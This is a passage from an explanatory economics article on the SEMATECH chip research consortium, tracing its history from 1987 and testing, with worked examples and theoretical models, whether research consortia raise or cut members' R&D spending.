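# SEMATECH and whether research consortia raise or cut their members' research spending

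## What SEMATECH was, and why its effect on research spending is disputed

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a research consortium, an organisation in which several firms, often competitors, jointly pay for research and share the results. Fourteen American chipmakers founded it in 1987, and the federal government paid nearly half of its budget for its first years. It aimed to improve how American firms manufactured computer chips, at a time when Japanese firms were doing it better and taking market share from them.

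*Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that SEMATECH became the most celebrated American venture of its kind and that little effort has gone into evaluating such programmes. In the best-known evaluation, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, the economists Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that SEMATECH led its members to spend less on research in total, and they interpreted the cut as a saving on duplicated work. Both the estimate and the interpretation are open to dispute. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it.

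### The Japanese challenge

The trade used the term "merchant producers" for chipmakers such as Intel that sold most of their chips to other companies, unlike firms such as IBM that made chips for their own machines. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the American merchants' share of the world market at nearly 60% in 1975 and below 45% in 1986. Over the same years, Japan's share rose from 20% to slightly over 45%. In dynamic random access memories (DRAMs), the standard memory chips of computers, the American merchants' share fell from near 100% to less than 5%.

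DRAMs mattered not only for their sales but also because making them helped firms improve their manufacturing. A DRAM consists mainly of one memory cell repeated hundreds of thousands of times, and factories make DRAMs by the million. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a Congressional Budget Office report, explained that this makes faults easy to see and gives manufacturers plenty of practice in fixing them. American firms had fallen behind in this skill. In the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that American factories brought 80 to 90% of their silicon wafers successfully to the end of the production line, while Japanese factories managed 98%.

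A gap in research budgets explains only a little of this. The usual measure is R&D intensity, a firm's research and development spending as a percentage of its sales. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the first annual report of the federal advisory council on the consortium, gives about 12% for American merchant firms in the mid-1980s and about 14% for Japanese firms, with similar absolute amounts. The larger differences were in capital spending and the focus of research. Japanese firms spent more than 30% of sales on plant and equipment, against about 15% for American firms. American research went mostly into designing new chips, and by Webre's figures, American chipmakers devoted only 10 to 15% of their research money to manufacturing. R&D intensity also changes when sales do. If a firm spends 10 on research and its sales drop from 100 to 80, its R&D intensity rises from 10%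 to 12.5%, even though its research spending hasn't changed.

The Pentagon was worried because American forces counted on better weapons to offset larger Soviet numbers, and those weapons needed better electronics, which depended on chips. The Defense Science Board argued that a country needed high-volume production to stay at the front of chip technology, and that only the commercial market could support such volume, since the Defense Department bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value. If American firms lost that market, the armed forces would soon have to get their most advanced chips abroad, which the Board considered unacceptable. Its main recommendation was a manufacturing institute that a consortium of chipmakers would run, with about $200 million a year of defence money for five years.

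Webre was less alarmed. World chip production had fallen 13.2% between 1984 and 1985, and American production 19.4%, so about two-thirds of the American decline would have happened even if every country had kept its share. American firms still led in microprocessors. But Webre agreed that manufacturing was the industry's weak point.

The idea of a joint remedy also came from Japan. In the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, the Japanese government had given rival electronics firms seed money for joint research into manufacturing. The Defense Science Board attributed much of Japan's success to such arrangements, in which firms avoided duplicating work on basic technology and then competed fiercely in products. American chipmakers, acting through their trade association, asked the government for help, a step the National Academies call unusual. The Reagan administration at first opposed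 a consortium as inappropriate industrial policy, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, but Congress approved one.

### The 1984 Act

Rivals who meet to plan research can also fix prices or agree to hold back new products. American antitrust law therefore made joint research risky, and it let injured parties sue for three times their losses. Congress reduced the risk in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the Act, courts may not treat a joint research venture as illegal per se, meaning unlawful whatever its effects. They must judge whether it is reasonable, considering its effects on competition, including competition in research. A venture can also limit its liability to actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, by notifying the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its members and aims within 90 days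 of its written agreement.

Webre reported that 59 ventures had registered by 1987. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits the Act with making SEMATECH possible, and says the example of the VLSI project led to the Act. The Justice Department notes that Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

Two limits on the protection bear on SEMATECH. First, it does not cover agreements about what members produce or how they market it. The institute that the Defense Science Board had in mind would have sold chips in limited numbers. The industry dropped commercial production from the plan, and supporters then argued that the consortium fell under the Act and needed no antitrust exemption of its own. Second, the protection does not cover agreements that restrict or require members' other research, except to prevent misuse of shared secrets. A consortium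 therefore could not safely order its members to spend more or less in their own laboratories, so any change in that spending had to be each firm's own choice.

### The consortium at its founding

The founding members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. According to the National Academies, they made up about 75% of the American semiconductor industry. Only US-owned firms could join, and in 1988 the consortium turned down the American subsidiary of Hitachi. The budget was roughly $200 million a year. The Defense Department provided up to $100 million of that in matching funds, and in practice its share was a little under half.

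SEMATECH built its own factory in Austin, Texas, to develop and test manufacturing methods. According to Mayer, the technical target was to produce chips with circuit lines 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide by 1993. The best mass-produced chips of 1989 had lines about 0.8 micrometres wide. The factory was for demonstration only, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. Its by-laws excluded the marketing and pricing of members' products from its agenda. Members remained free to do any research they liked outside the consortium.

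Irwin and Klenow report that about 220 of SEMATECH's roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms and stayed in Austin for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told congressional auditors that this personal contact was the easiest way to transfer the technology to member firms. Under the founding rules, SEMATECH would license its knowledge only to members for two years, and equipment makers that had developed a product with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members.

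In 1994, after the consortium shifted its efforts towards chip-equipment makers, its board decided to take no federal money beyond fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). By then the government's contribution was nearing its final total of about $850 million.

### Who paid what

Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Firms with sales under $100 million therefore owed more than 1%, and firms with sales over $1.5 billion owed less. The last column below assumes that each firm spent 12.3% of its sales on research, the average that Irwin and Klenow cite for American merchant chipmakers in 1989.

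| Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues owed | Dues as share of sales | Dues as share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million (floor) | 2% | 16% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% | 8% |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million (cap) | 0.5% | 4% |

The smallest of these firms pays at four times the rate of the largest. The minimum contribution applies to firms with sales below $100 million, and the cap to those with sales above $1.5 billion. Executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more. The planners wanted a cap so that no single company could dominate the consortium. Irwin and Klenow point out that a minimum contribution stops firms from paying almost nothing and benefiting from what the others pay.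 Every member had a vote on the board, whatever its dues.

For all three firms, the dues are a small part of the research budget. SEMATECH's effect on a member's total research spending (its dues plus the research it pays for and carries out itself) therefore depends mostly on how much the member changed its own research. The firm with $500 million in sales, for example, spends $61.5 million on research before it joins. If it pays its $5 million in dues and cuts its own research by the same amount, its total doesn't change. If it cuts its own research by $20 million, because the consortium now does work the firm used to do, its total falls by $15 million.

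### Spending less and knowing as much

Whether such a fall is a loss depends on what the money was spent on. Suppose two chipmakers duplicate research by each paying 10 for the same experiment. If they instead form a consortium, pay 5 each in dues and run the experiment once, their combined spending halves from 20 to 10, and both still get the result. If each has sales of 100, its R&D intensity, counting the dues, drops from 10% to 5%.

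A firm's effective R&D is the research knowledge it can use, whoever paid for it. Economists express it as the amount the firm would have had to spend on its own research to produce that knowledge. In the example, each firm's effective R&D stays at 10 after the consortium forms.

A small change to the numbers reverses the result. Suppose the experiment costs 16, its result is worth 10 to each firm, and whatever one firm learns soon reaches the other. This is a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that reaches other firms without payment. Neither firm will run the experiment alone, because it would pay 16 to gain 10, even though the two together would gain 20. Each would prefer to free-ride, which means using research that others paid for while contributing little or nothing. If both firms wait for the other to pay, nobody runs the experiment. A consortium that commits each firm to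 dues of 8 funds the experiment, which raises total spending from nothing to 16 and also increases knowledge.

Webre thought research on chip manufacturing looked like this second case. He cited a study of market shares in which firms that introduced a radically new chip kept their lead about three-quarters of the time, while those that introduced an incremental improvement lost it about two-thirds of the time. Firms therefore had good reason to spend on novel designs and leave research on manufacturing methods to others. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers together spent $700 million to $800 million a year on manufacturing research, so SEMATECH's planned $250 million would raise that total by about a third. Webre added that firms might find part of the money by doing less research on product design, in which case their total research spending would grow by less than their spending on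 manufacturing research, or not at all.

Lower spending can also be clearly harmful. If the two firms had been running different experiments at 10 each, and the consortium chose only one of them, spending would halve as in the first example, but the result of the other experiment would be lost. Webre listed among the plan's risks that an industry that settles on a single research programme could "guess wrong" and be overtaken by foreign rivals. Nobody could tell this case from the removal of duplication by looking only at the firms' accounts.

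Did SEMATECH lead its members to spend more on research or less? And would either result be good? Irwin and Klenow tested the first question against two competing hypotheses. The sharing hypothesis is that the consortium removes duplicated research, so members can spend less for the same knowledge. Under the commitment hypothesis, it binds members to spend more on research with large spillovers.

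The difference between the two hypotheses matters a good deal to taxpayers. Firms already have a private incentive to stop paying twice for the same experiment, and Irwin and Klenow conclude that the sharing hypothesis offers no rationale for a public subsidy. The commitment hypothesis does offer one, because any member could leave on two years' notice and let the others bear the cost, and federal money was a reason to stay. Both hypotheses can also be true at once, in which case a member's total research spending might barely change while it saved heavily on one kind of research and spent heavily on another.

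## How SEMATECH's mission changed: the historical record

SEMATECH's founding plan put most of the money into a shared factory, where engineers from rival firms would develop manufacturing processes together. From 1989, a growing share went to the companies that supply chip factories with machines. Members already did process research in their own laboratories, whereas much of the research on machines took place at the suppliers. A dollar of dues may therefore have replaced a very different amount of a member's own research in 1991 than in 1988.

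### The shared factory

Executives from several member firms and suppliers drew up the first research plan in 1987. They meant to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) describes three phases of work. The consortium would first make chips with 0.8-micrometre lines, then match Japan at 0.5 micrometres, and finally overtake it at 0.35.

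The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported that the first phase called for high-yield production of two memory chips at factory scale. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore recalled that IBM was to provide the technology for one and AT&T for the other. SEMATECH chose Austin in January 1988, installed its first machines in October and opened the factory in November. It spent $177 million on the buildings in its first two years, according to figures in GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

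Sharing process knowledge proved much harder than building the factory. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) identifies the chipmakers' reluctance to share it as the main reason the consortium changed course. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and firms often learn by experiment which settings work on which machines, without a full scientific explanation. Rivals find such knowledge hard to copy. It also largely determines a factory's yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 100 chips and costs $1,000 to process. A firm with a yield of 80% pays $12.50 per working chip, while a rival with a yield of 60% pays $16.67. If the first firm teaches the second its methods, it gives away its 25% cost advantage.

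The members also wanted different things. Some expected to receive the next generation of technology, Moore said, while others expected joint research on manufacturing, and the consortium made little progress at first despite spending heavily on production lines. It found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which made no sense because it could not sell the chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, agree that the original aim was hard to achieve, but add that the more modest aims that replaced it produced significant tangible results.

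Members did learn something from each other by talking. Before the consortium, fear of antitrust suits had kept them from discussing their manufacturing problems, except at certain conferences. GAO reported that once they could talk, many discovered they were guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. Moore said that the members' internal research became more efficient as a result, with less duplication and fewer dead ends. He had co-founded a member firm and gave no figures, but his account is direct testimony for the sharing hypothesis. It also suggests that some of the saving came from conversation, which costs very little, rather than from SEMATECH's expensive factory.

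### The turn to equipment makers

Early in 1989 a SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy more than 60% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from Japanese suppliers and less than 40% from American ones. The consortium concluded that American suppliers would not survive such a loss of sales without a major effort to help them. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel and SEMATECH's first chief executive, left the consortium's own factory partly complete and moved money to outside projects. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011) dates this change of direction to February 1989.

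Rivals could work together more easily on machines, because all the members bought them and none needed to reveal how it ran its own production line. But the suppliers feared that their designs would leak to competitors. Ham and colleagues report that SEMATECH therefore came to run most equipment projects at the suppliers' own sites and generally let the suppliers own the resulting patents.

SEMATECH quickly shifted its spending to outside work, which took about half its budget by 1991. Irwin and Klenow cite figures of under $30 million for projects with equipment makers in 1989 and about $130 million, out of a budget of $233 million, in 1991. SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reported that the consortium had raised its planned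 outside research for 1990 from $84 million to $137 million. The outside share of the 1991 budget was 48% according to GAO's later figures, shown in the table below, and 56% when calculated from Irwin and Klenow's.

| Period | Outside research | Total | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan (1987) | not fixed | about $200 million a year | under 20% |
| 1988–92, spent or budgeted | $371 million | $990 million | 37% |
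| 1991 alone | not given | not given | 48% |
| Plan for 1993–97 | $561 million | $1,000 million | 56% |

Over its first five years, SEMATECH spent $349 million building and running its own facilities, nearly as much as it spent on outside research. By 1992 the factory was running at about 60% of capacity, and GAO thought a cheaper one, built to test single machines instead of a whole production line, might have been enough. The change of plan also left SEMATECH with machines it no longer needed. For example, it bought a memory tester for $500,000 in May 1989 and sold it for $105,000 two years later.

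SEMATECH spent a good part of its early money on buildings and equipment that it did not fully use. The members' accounts would not show this, because dues counted as research spending however little anyone learned from them. NCR, for instance, told GAO that it spent 12% of its chip sales on research, a figure that included the 1% it paid to SEMATECH.

SEMATECH's supplier projects were mainly of two types. By April 1992 it had signed 30 joint development contracts for the next generation of machines and 13 improvement contracts for existing ones. One improvement project concerned steppers, which project circuit patterns onto a wafer with light. SEMATECH bought 14 steppers from GCA, an American maker, and placed them in the factories of four members, which ran them and recorded how they performed. SEMATECH also wrote a standard procedure for testing new machines and a standard method for working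 out what a machine costs over its life. At least eight members adopted the cost method.

Here SEMATECH clearly removed duplication, because each chipmaker would otherwise have tested the same machine itself and asked the supplier for its own modifications. GAO describes how requests from several firms had led Silicon Valley Group, another equipment maker, to attempt 28 subsystems at once for a single machine. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, the top ten became the standard version, and development took nine months less.

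The suppliers, on the other hand, may have spent more. Nine of 11 companies with joint development contracts told GAO that the projects had let them speed up their research or do more of it. If members saved on testing while suppliers expanded their research, a study of chipmakers' accounts alone would show a fall in research spending but not the suppliers' increase.

Issues in Science and Technology notes that SEMATECH's research looked only three to five years ahead, and that work such as setting performance standards for machines was closer to adopting technology than to creating it. Such work can still have large spillovers, because a better machine helps every chipmaker that can buy it. The consortium's members disagreed about who could buy the machines and how soon.

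### The holdback rule

SEMATECH's first contracts made suppliers wait a year before selling to non-members. The rule was meant to stop free-riding, but suppliers also lost sales because of it. Japanese chipmakers bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, so an American supplier that had to turn them away for a year would struggle to compete with Japanese suppliers that sold to everyone. Non-members and equipment makers attacked the rule fiercely.

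In 1991 SEMATECH gave up its members' exclusive right to buy the equipment it helped suppliers develop. Under the new clause, members could still order and receive a machine first, but the supplier could sell it anywhere in the world, including to the members' Japanese competitors, as soon as it was ready for market. Irwin and Klenow put the members' remaining head start at six to nine months. SEMATECH also dropped its rule that only members could have access to its knowledge for the first two years.

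Rockwell, a SEMATECH member, described the result to GAO as a paradox. American chipmakers needed competitive American suppliers, but the suppliers could be competitive only if they sold to Japan, and those sales reduced the American chipmakers' advantage. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem without specific benefits for members.

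Companies outside SEMATECH were slow to benefit from it. In 1991 and 1992, GAO interviewed executives of ten American chipmakers that had not joined. It found that their companies had generally received slight benefits at most, although half of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. At the time, much of the improved equipment was only starting to reach the market.

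The holdback rule is important to the commitment hypothesis because, like the federal subsidy, it gave members a reason to stay. SEMATECH weakened that incentive in late 1991, and the first members announced their departure in January 1992. The timing suggests a link, but the firms that left complained about something else.

### Departures and the failure of GCA

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three objected that the consortium had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was funding equipment companies instead. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected when they joined. Both had cared more about better manufacturing methods that would raise yields and cut costs than about the next generation of machines. Micron did not answer GAO's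 questions.

These firms wanted the research that SEMATECH had first promised, and they left when the consortium stopped providing it. SEMATECH was therefore more useful to some members than to others, and the firms that stayed were probably those for which the new programme worked best. No American firms joined to replace those that left. One obstacle was a rule that new members had to pay dues for every year since the founding. The consortium had adopted this rule so that firms would not wait to see whether it succeeded before joining.

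SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. The consortium spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mostly on work with GCA and Silicon Valley Group. American firms' share of world lithography equipment sales had fallen from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988, and by 1991 Japanese competitors controlled more than 80% of the stepper market. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) found that two projects with principal American suppliers were behind schedule. But by mid-1992 GAO was reporting that GCA and Silicon Valley Group had closed the technical gap with Japan. Digital Equipment planned to use GCA's new steppers in its next factory, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced model to develop processes.

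GCA closed soon afterwards. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the consortium's investment in the company at $75 million and calls it perhaps SEMATECH's biggest failure. Critics at the time blamed a fixation on rescuing American companies in a business that was becoming global.

The episode shows that research spending can produce knowledge without producing much benefit. The project cost a great deal and produced machines that several members thought good enough to buy. Its value to the country depended on GCA selling enough of them to survive, and GCA did not. The members had helped pay for the research, but each firm still decided for itself where to place most of its future orders.

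### The 1992 plan and the roadmap

William Spencer, who succeeded Noyce, gave SEMATECH a new long-range strategy in 1992, known as SEMATECH II. Its central aim was for members to bring in a new generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", every two years, when the industry was doing so about every three. Each node had smaller circuits than the last. The accompanying budget assumed $200 million a year until 1997 and gave more than half of it to outside research from the start.

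The main instrument was the roadmap. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes how chipmakers and their suppliers jointly worked out which technologies the next generation of chips would need, when each had to be ready, and which were likely to delay the rest. Firms then directed extra research to the technologies likely to cause delays. A government advisory committee began the process with a workshop, and the first official national roadmap followed in 1994. That edition still assumed three years between technology nodes, but the next node arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition planned for two-year intervals.

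Flamm, who had helped shape policy towards SEMATECH as a Defense Department official, thinks the roadmap clearly helped but was not the only cause. Competition was also growing worldwide, and introducing new technology faster was a natural response.

The roadmap could raise or lower members' research spending. It reduced the risk that firms would develop incompatible technologies or leave gaps in the research, so they got more from each research dollar. But it also set a pace that every firm had to match. Some in the industry repeatedly asked for a slower cycle because the fixed costs of research and new factories were so high. Flamm explains that no firm would slow down alone while its rivals were likely to reach the market first with better technology. A consortium that saved its members money on each generation of technology could still leave them spending more per year if the generations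 came faster.

### The end of federal money and the entry of foreign firms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the government's share, proposed in 1992 to phase out SEMATECH's dedicated funding. It would give the consortium $80 million in 1993 and then make it compete with companies and universities for project money. GAO asked the members whether they would make up the $20 million shortfall. Ten of the 12 remaining members indicated they would not pay more. Texas Instruments said the money would have to come out of other work, such as developing new products, and AT&T said it would come from internal research projects.

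In these answers, the firms described research budgets that were more or less fixed, so higher dues would have left a member's total research spending unchanged. But the firms were arguing for continued federal money and had good reason to describe the alternative as painful.

Congress kept funding SEMATECH until the consortium chose, in 1994, to give up the money. By then the industry had recovered, and Congress was growing more sceptical of aid to particular industries. Whether the government got value for its money depends on what it wanted from SEMATECH. Benzmiller concludes that the government received no tangible return, because it could not steer the consortium towards its own research needs. But DARPA had told GAO that its main purpose was to strengthen the American manufacturing base, and that technology for the Pentagon's own facilities came second.

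SEMATECH now had to find new members or do less, and Ham and colleagues report that it did both. Its annual budget fell from $200 million to $180 million in 1995–96 and about $160 million in 1997–98. Public funding fell from half the budget to nothing, so the private contribution rose from about $100 million a year to about $160 million, some of it from foreign firms.

The foreign firms joined SEMATECH through a project on larger silicon wafers. Chipmakers wanted to move from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones, which hold more chips. Intel had led one earlier move to a larger size and IBM the next, and each had paid suppliers to develop the new machines. Both reported that the cost outweighed the benefit of being first. Machines for 300-millimetre wafers would probably cost more than $10 billion to develop, against roughly $1 billion for the previous generation, and no firm was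 willing to lead. This resembles the situation behind the commitment hypothesis.

In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative with 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Each paid roughly $2 million for the first 18 months. The initiative tested machines and agreed on standards, but suppliers had to pay for developing the machines. The chip market turned down in 1997, and high-volume production on 300mm wafers, which firms had expected in 2000, slipped to 2002 or later. Suppliers that had kept to the chipmakers' timetable had spent $25 million or more on each machine and were now worse off than those that had ignored the timetable.

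The chipmakers had largely avoided the expense of joint development, but part of the apparent saving in their research budgets was a cost that had moved to their suppliers. The case also supports Webre's warning that an industry with a single research programme might guess wrong, though here the mistake was about timing.

SEMATECH created an international subsidiary in 1998 and reorganised itself as International SEMATECH in 1999. Foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the years of federal funding, a rule meant to calm fears in Washington. By the 2000s, Flamm writes, the organisation bore little resemblance to an industrial laboratory. It mainly ran the roadmap, organised standards and coordinated projects that others carried out. It received no annual federal subsidy, but Texas and New York, where it had facilities, gave it significant sums. It later moved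 its headquarters to Albany, New York, where the state's nanotechnology college absorbed it in 2015.

### SEMATECH and the wider recovery

American chipmakers regained much of their lost market share in the early 1990s, and SEMATECH often gets part of the credit. The best evidence for this concerns yields. VLSI Research estimated the average share of chips that passed the last electrical test before workers cut the wafer apart:

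| Average yield (%) | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Japan | 75 | 79 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Gap | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The firm credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap. But American yields rose by seven points in 1988, and SEMATECH did not open its factory until November of that year and turned to suppliers even later. At least the first part of the improvement must have had other causes, which may have continued to raise yields afterwards.

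SEMATECH did reach its technical goal by the beginning of 1993, when it had shown that it could make chips with 0.35-micrometre lines using only American equipment. It had expected this to put American firms ahead of Japan, but SEMATECH and several members said it only brought them level in equipment. Its work also led some members to buy more American machines. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory abroad, but almost 80% of what it installed was American. These purchases benefited suppliers, but they are weak evidence of how many chips Motorola then sold.

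The dollar also lost roughly half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese production more expensive in dollars. VLSI Research found in 1992 that the cost of processing a wafer had become about equal in the United States and Japan. It attributed this mainly to the stronger yen and to higher Japanese labour, land and financing costs, and secondarily to better use of equipment in American factories.

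In a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost and to open its own market to foreign chips.

American firms also changed what they made. Intel gave up DRAMs in the mid-1980s and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Japanese firms were weaker in that market. Flamm reports that microprocessors made up 29% of American chip shipments by value in 1995 and more than 46% in 2004. An industry can regain market share by switching to products where it is stronger, without improving its manufacturing.

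Even the timing of the recovery is uncertain. The market research firm Dataquest recorded a rise in the American share from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991. AT&T cautioned that American firms usually held their share in recessions and lost it in the upturns that followed, but this time the gains lasted. Moore said that many factors were responsible and that SEMATECH had certainly played a part, and market shares can establish little more than that. Irwin and Klenow thought SEMATECH's effect on the recovery exceedingly difficult to test, so they compared its members with other American chipmakers, since both groups faced the same exchange rate and trade agreement.

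### A successor

Congress returned to the idea in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $11 billion for chip research and called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center. CSIS described the planned centre as the part of the Act most like SEMATECH, though with a larger budget and a wider scope, and recommended that it adopt SEMATECH's roadmaps and its practice of borrowing engineers from member firms. Supporters also drew a lesson from GCA and allowed for partners in Europe and Japan. The Commerce Department chose Natcast, a new non-profit company, to run the centre. In August 2025, under a new administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement with Natcast invalid and moved to take back up to $7.4 billion, and the company laid off most of its staff. Natcast depended almost entirely on government money, whereas SEMATECH's members had paid half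 its costs from the beginning and could keep it going when federal funding ended.

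## What economic theory predicts for members' spending

In economic theory, a research consortium can either raise or cut its members' research spending. Irwin and Klenow note that the prediction depends heavily on a model's assumptions. These include how far research spills over without the consortium and how much business one firm's research takes from its rivals. They also include whether members can still do their own research, whether they can choose their own dues, and whether the consortium spreads knowledge among them.

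### Rivals that set research levels together

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that make the same product, and much of the later theory builds on this model. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. The spillover rate, β, is the share of one firm's cost reduction that its rival also gets for free. If β is 0.2, research that cuts the first firm's unit cost by $10 also cuts the second firm's by $2.

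The firms can choose their research levels separately, or together so as to maximise their joint profit. Either way, they compete afterwards in selling the product. Each firm's research level x, which is the cut in unit cost that its own research achieves, is then:

- if they choose separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- if they choose together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

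Here a is the price at which nobody would buy the product, A is the unit cost before any research, and b is the fall in price for each extra unit sold. The parameter γ sets how quickly research costs rise. A research level of x costs γx²/2, so a firm must spend four times as much to double its cost reduction.

The two formulas differ only in that the one for joint decisions has 1 + β where the one for separate decisions has 2 − β. These terms are equal when the spillover rate, β, is 0.5, and 1 + β is larger at higher rates. Firms therefore do more research when they decide together if β is above 0.5, and less if it is below.

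The table shows both cases for a market in which nobody buys at $200 and each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1. A unit costs $100 to make before any research, and cutting that cost by x dollars takes x² dollars of research.

| Spillover rate | Firms decide | Research level (x) | Research spending per firm | Unit cost falls by | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | separately | $26.3 | $693 | $31.6 | $112 |
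| 0.2 | together | $15.9 | $252 | $19.0 | $121 |
| 0.8 | separately | $17.5 | $308 | $31.6 | $112 |
| 0.8 | together | $31.3 | $977 | $56.3 | $96 |

Deciding research spending jointly cuts it by almost two-thirds when spillovers are low and more than triples it when they are high, because one firm's research affects the other's sales. When a firm lowers its own unit cost by $1, its rival's output changes by (2β − 1)/3b units, where β is the spillover rate. At a spillover rate of 0.2, the rival sells 0.2 units less because it has learned little and now faces a competitor with lower costs. At 0.8, it sells 0.2 units more. Unlike firms that decide separately, firms that decide together take this effect into account, so they do less of the research that mainly takes customers from each other and more of the research that helps them both.

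When spillovers are low, cooperation in research reduces firms' spending, leaving firms knowing less and buyers paying more. This fall can't come from eliminating duplication, because in the model one firm's results always add something to the other's. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also find that society would benefit from more research than the firms do, whether or not they cooperate. A fall in members' spending might therefore mean that rivals have stopped paying twice for the same experiment, or that they have cut back on research competition that benefited their customers.

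SEMATECH's equipment research seems to have spilled over more than its process research. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general research, done before firms develop particular products, spills over more than applied development, and that rivals can use each other's results more easily when the product is standardised. DRAMs were standardised, but SEMATECH's members found that production-line settings were hard to copy, which suggests a low spillover rate for process research. An improved machine, by contrast, helped every chipmaker that could buy it. On this reasoning, joint decisions would tend to cut spending on the process research that SEMATECH first planned and raise it on the equipment research that it later funded.

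The model fits SEMATECH only loosely because it assumes two firms that decide jointly on all their research. SEMATECH's members decided jointly only on the consortium's programme and dues, and the 1984 Act did not protect agreements to limit what they did in their own laboratories.

### Sharing results with and without a commitment to pay

In the table, firms that choose their research levels together learn no more from each other than firms that choose separately. But a consortium also shares results among its members, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin treat complete sharing as a spillover rate of 1. At that rate, the same formulas give a research level of $14.3 if the firms decide separately and $40 if they decide together.

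Suppose two rivals with a spillover rate of 0.2 agree to share their research but still set their research budgets separately. Each firm's spending falls from $693 to $204 because it can rely on the other's work. Research now lowers each firm's unit cost by $28.6, compared with $31.6 before they shared. Free-riding thus cuts spending by about 70% but usable knowledge by only about 10%.

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) compared independent research with a joint venture that gives all its results to every partner. They considered each with and without joint decisions on funding. According to Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang's summary in the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited*, joint ventures with coordinated funding yield the most effective R&D of the four arrangements, and joint ventures with uncoordinated funding yield the least.

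Goeree and Hinloopen (2005), in *Cooperation in the Classroom*, turned this model into a game for economics students. Pairs of students played rival sellers, who first invested in lowering their costs and then decided how much to sell. In one version, each seller's costs fell with the pair's total investment, but the two chose their investments separately. In another, they first had to make a binding agreement on their investments. At a summer school where students played both versions, average investment was significantly higher with the binding agreement. The game shows that people with little at stake soon notice the chance to free-ride, though it can't show how chipmakers behave.

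SEMATECH fell somewhere between these arrangements. Its dues followed a formula, so a member could not quietly pay less, but a firm could still stay out or leave. Members also kept competing through their own research. Flamm and Wang point out that the models generally assume that every firm in the industry joins. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that two competing ventures can lead to lower prices for buyers than one consortium for the whole industry.

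### How much of their own research members can give up

Irwin and Klenow use a simpler model, which leaves out rivalry between members. It looks at a firm that already has a laboratory and now gets additional research from a consortium. The firm's effective R&D is:

effective R&D = own research + (1 + λ)θ × pooled dues

The matching rate, λ, is the amount the government adds for each dollar of dues. If λ is 1, the consortium has twice the pooled dues to spend. The usefulness parameter, θ, is the amount of a member's own research that one dollar of consortium research can replace, and it can differ between firms.

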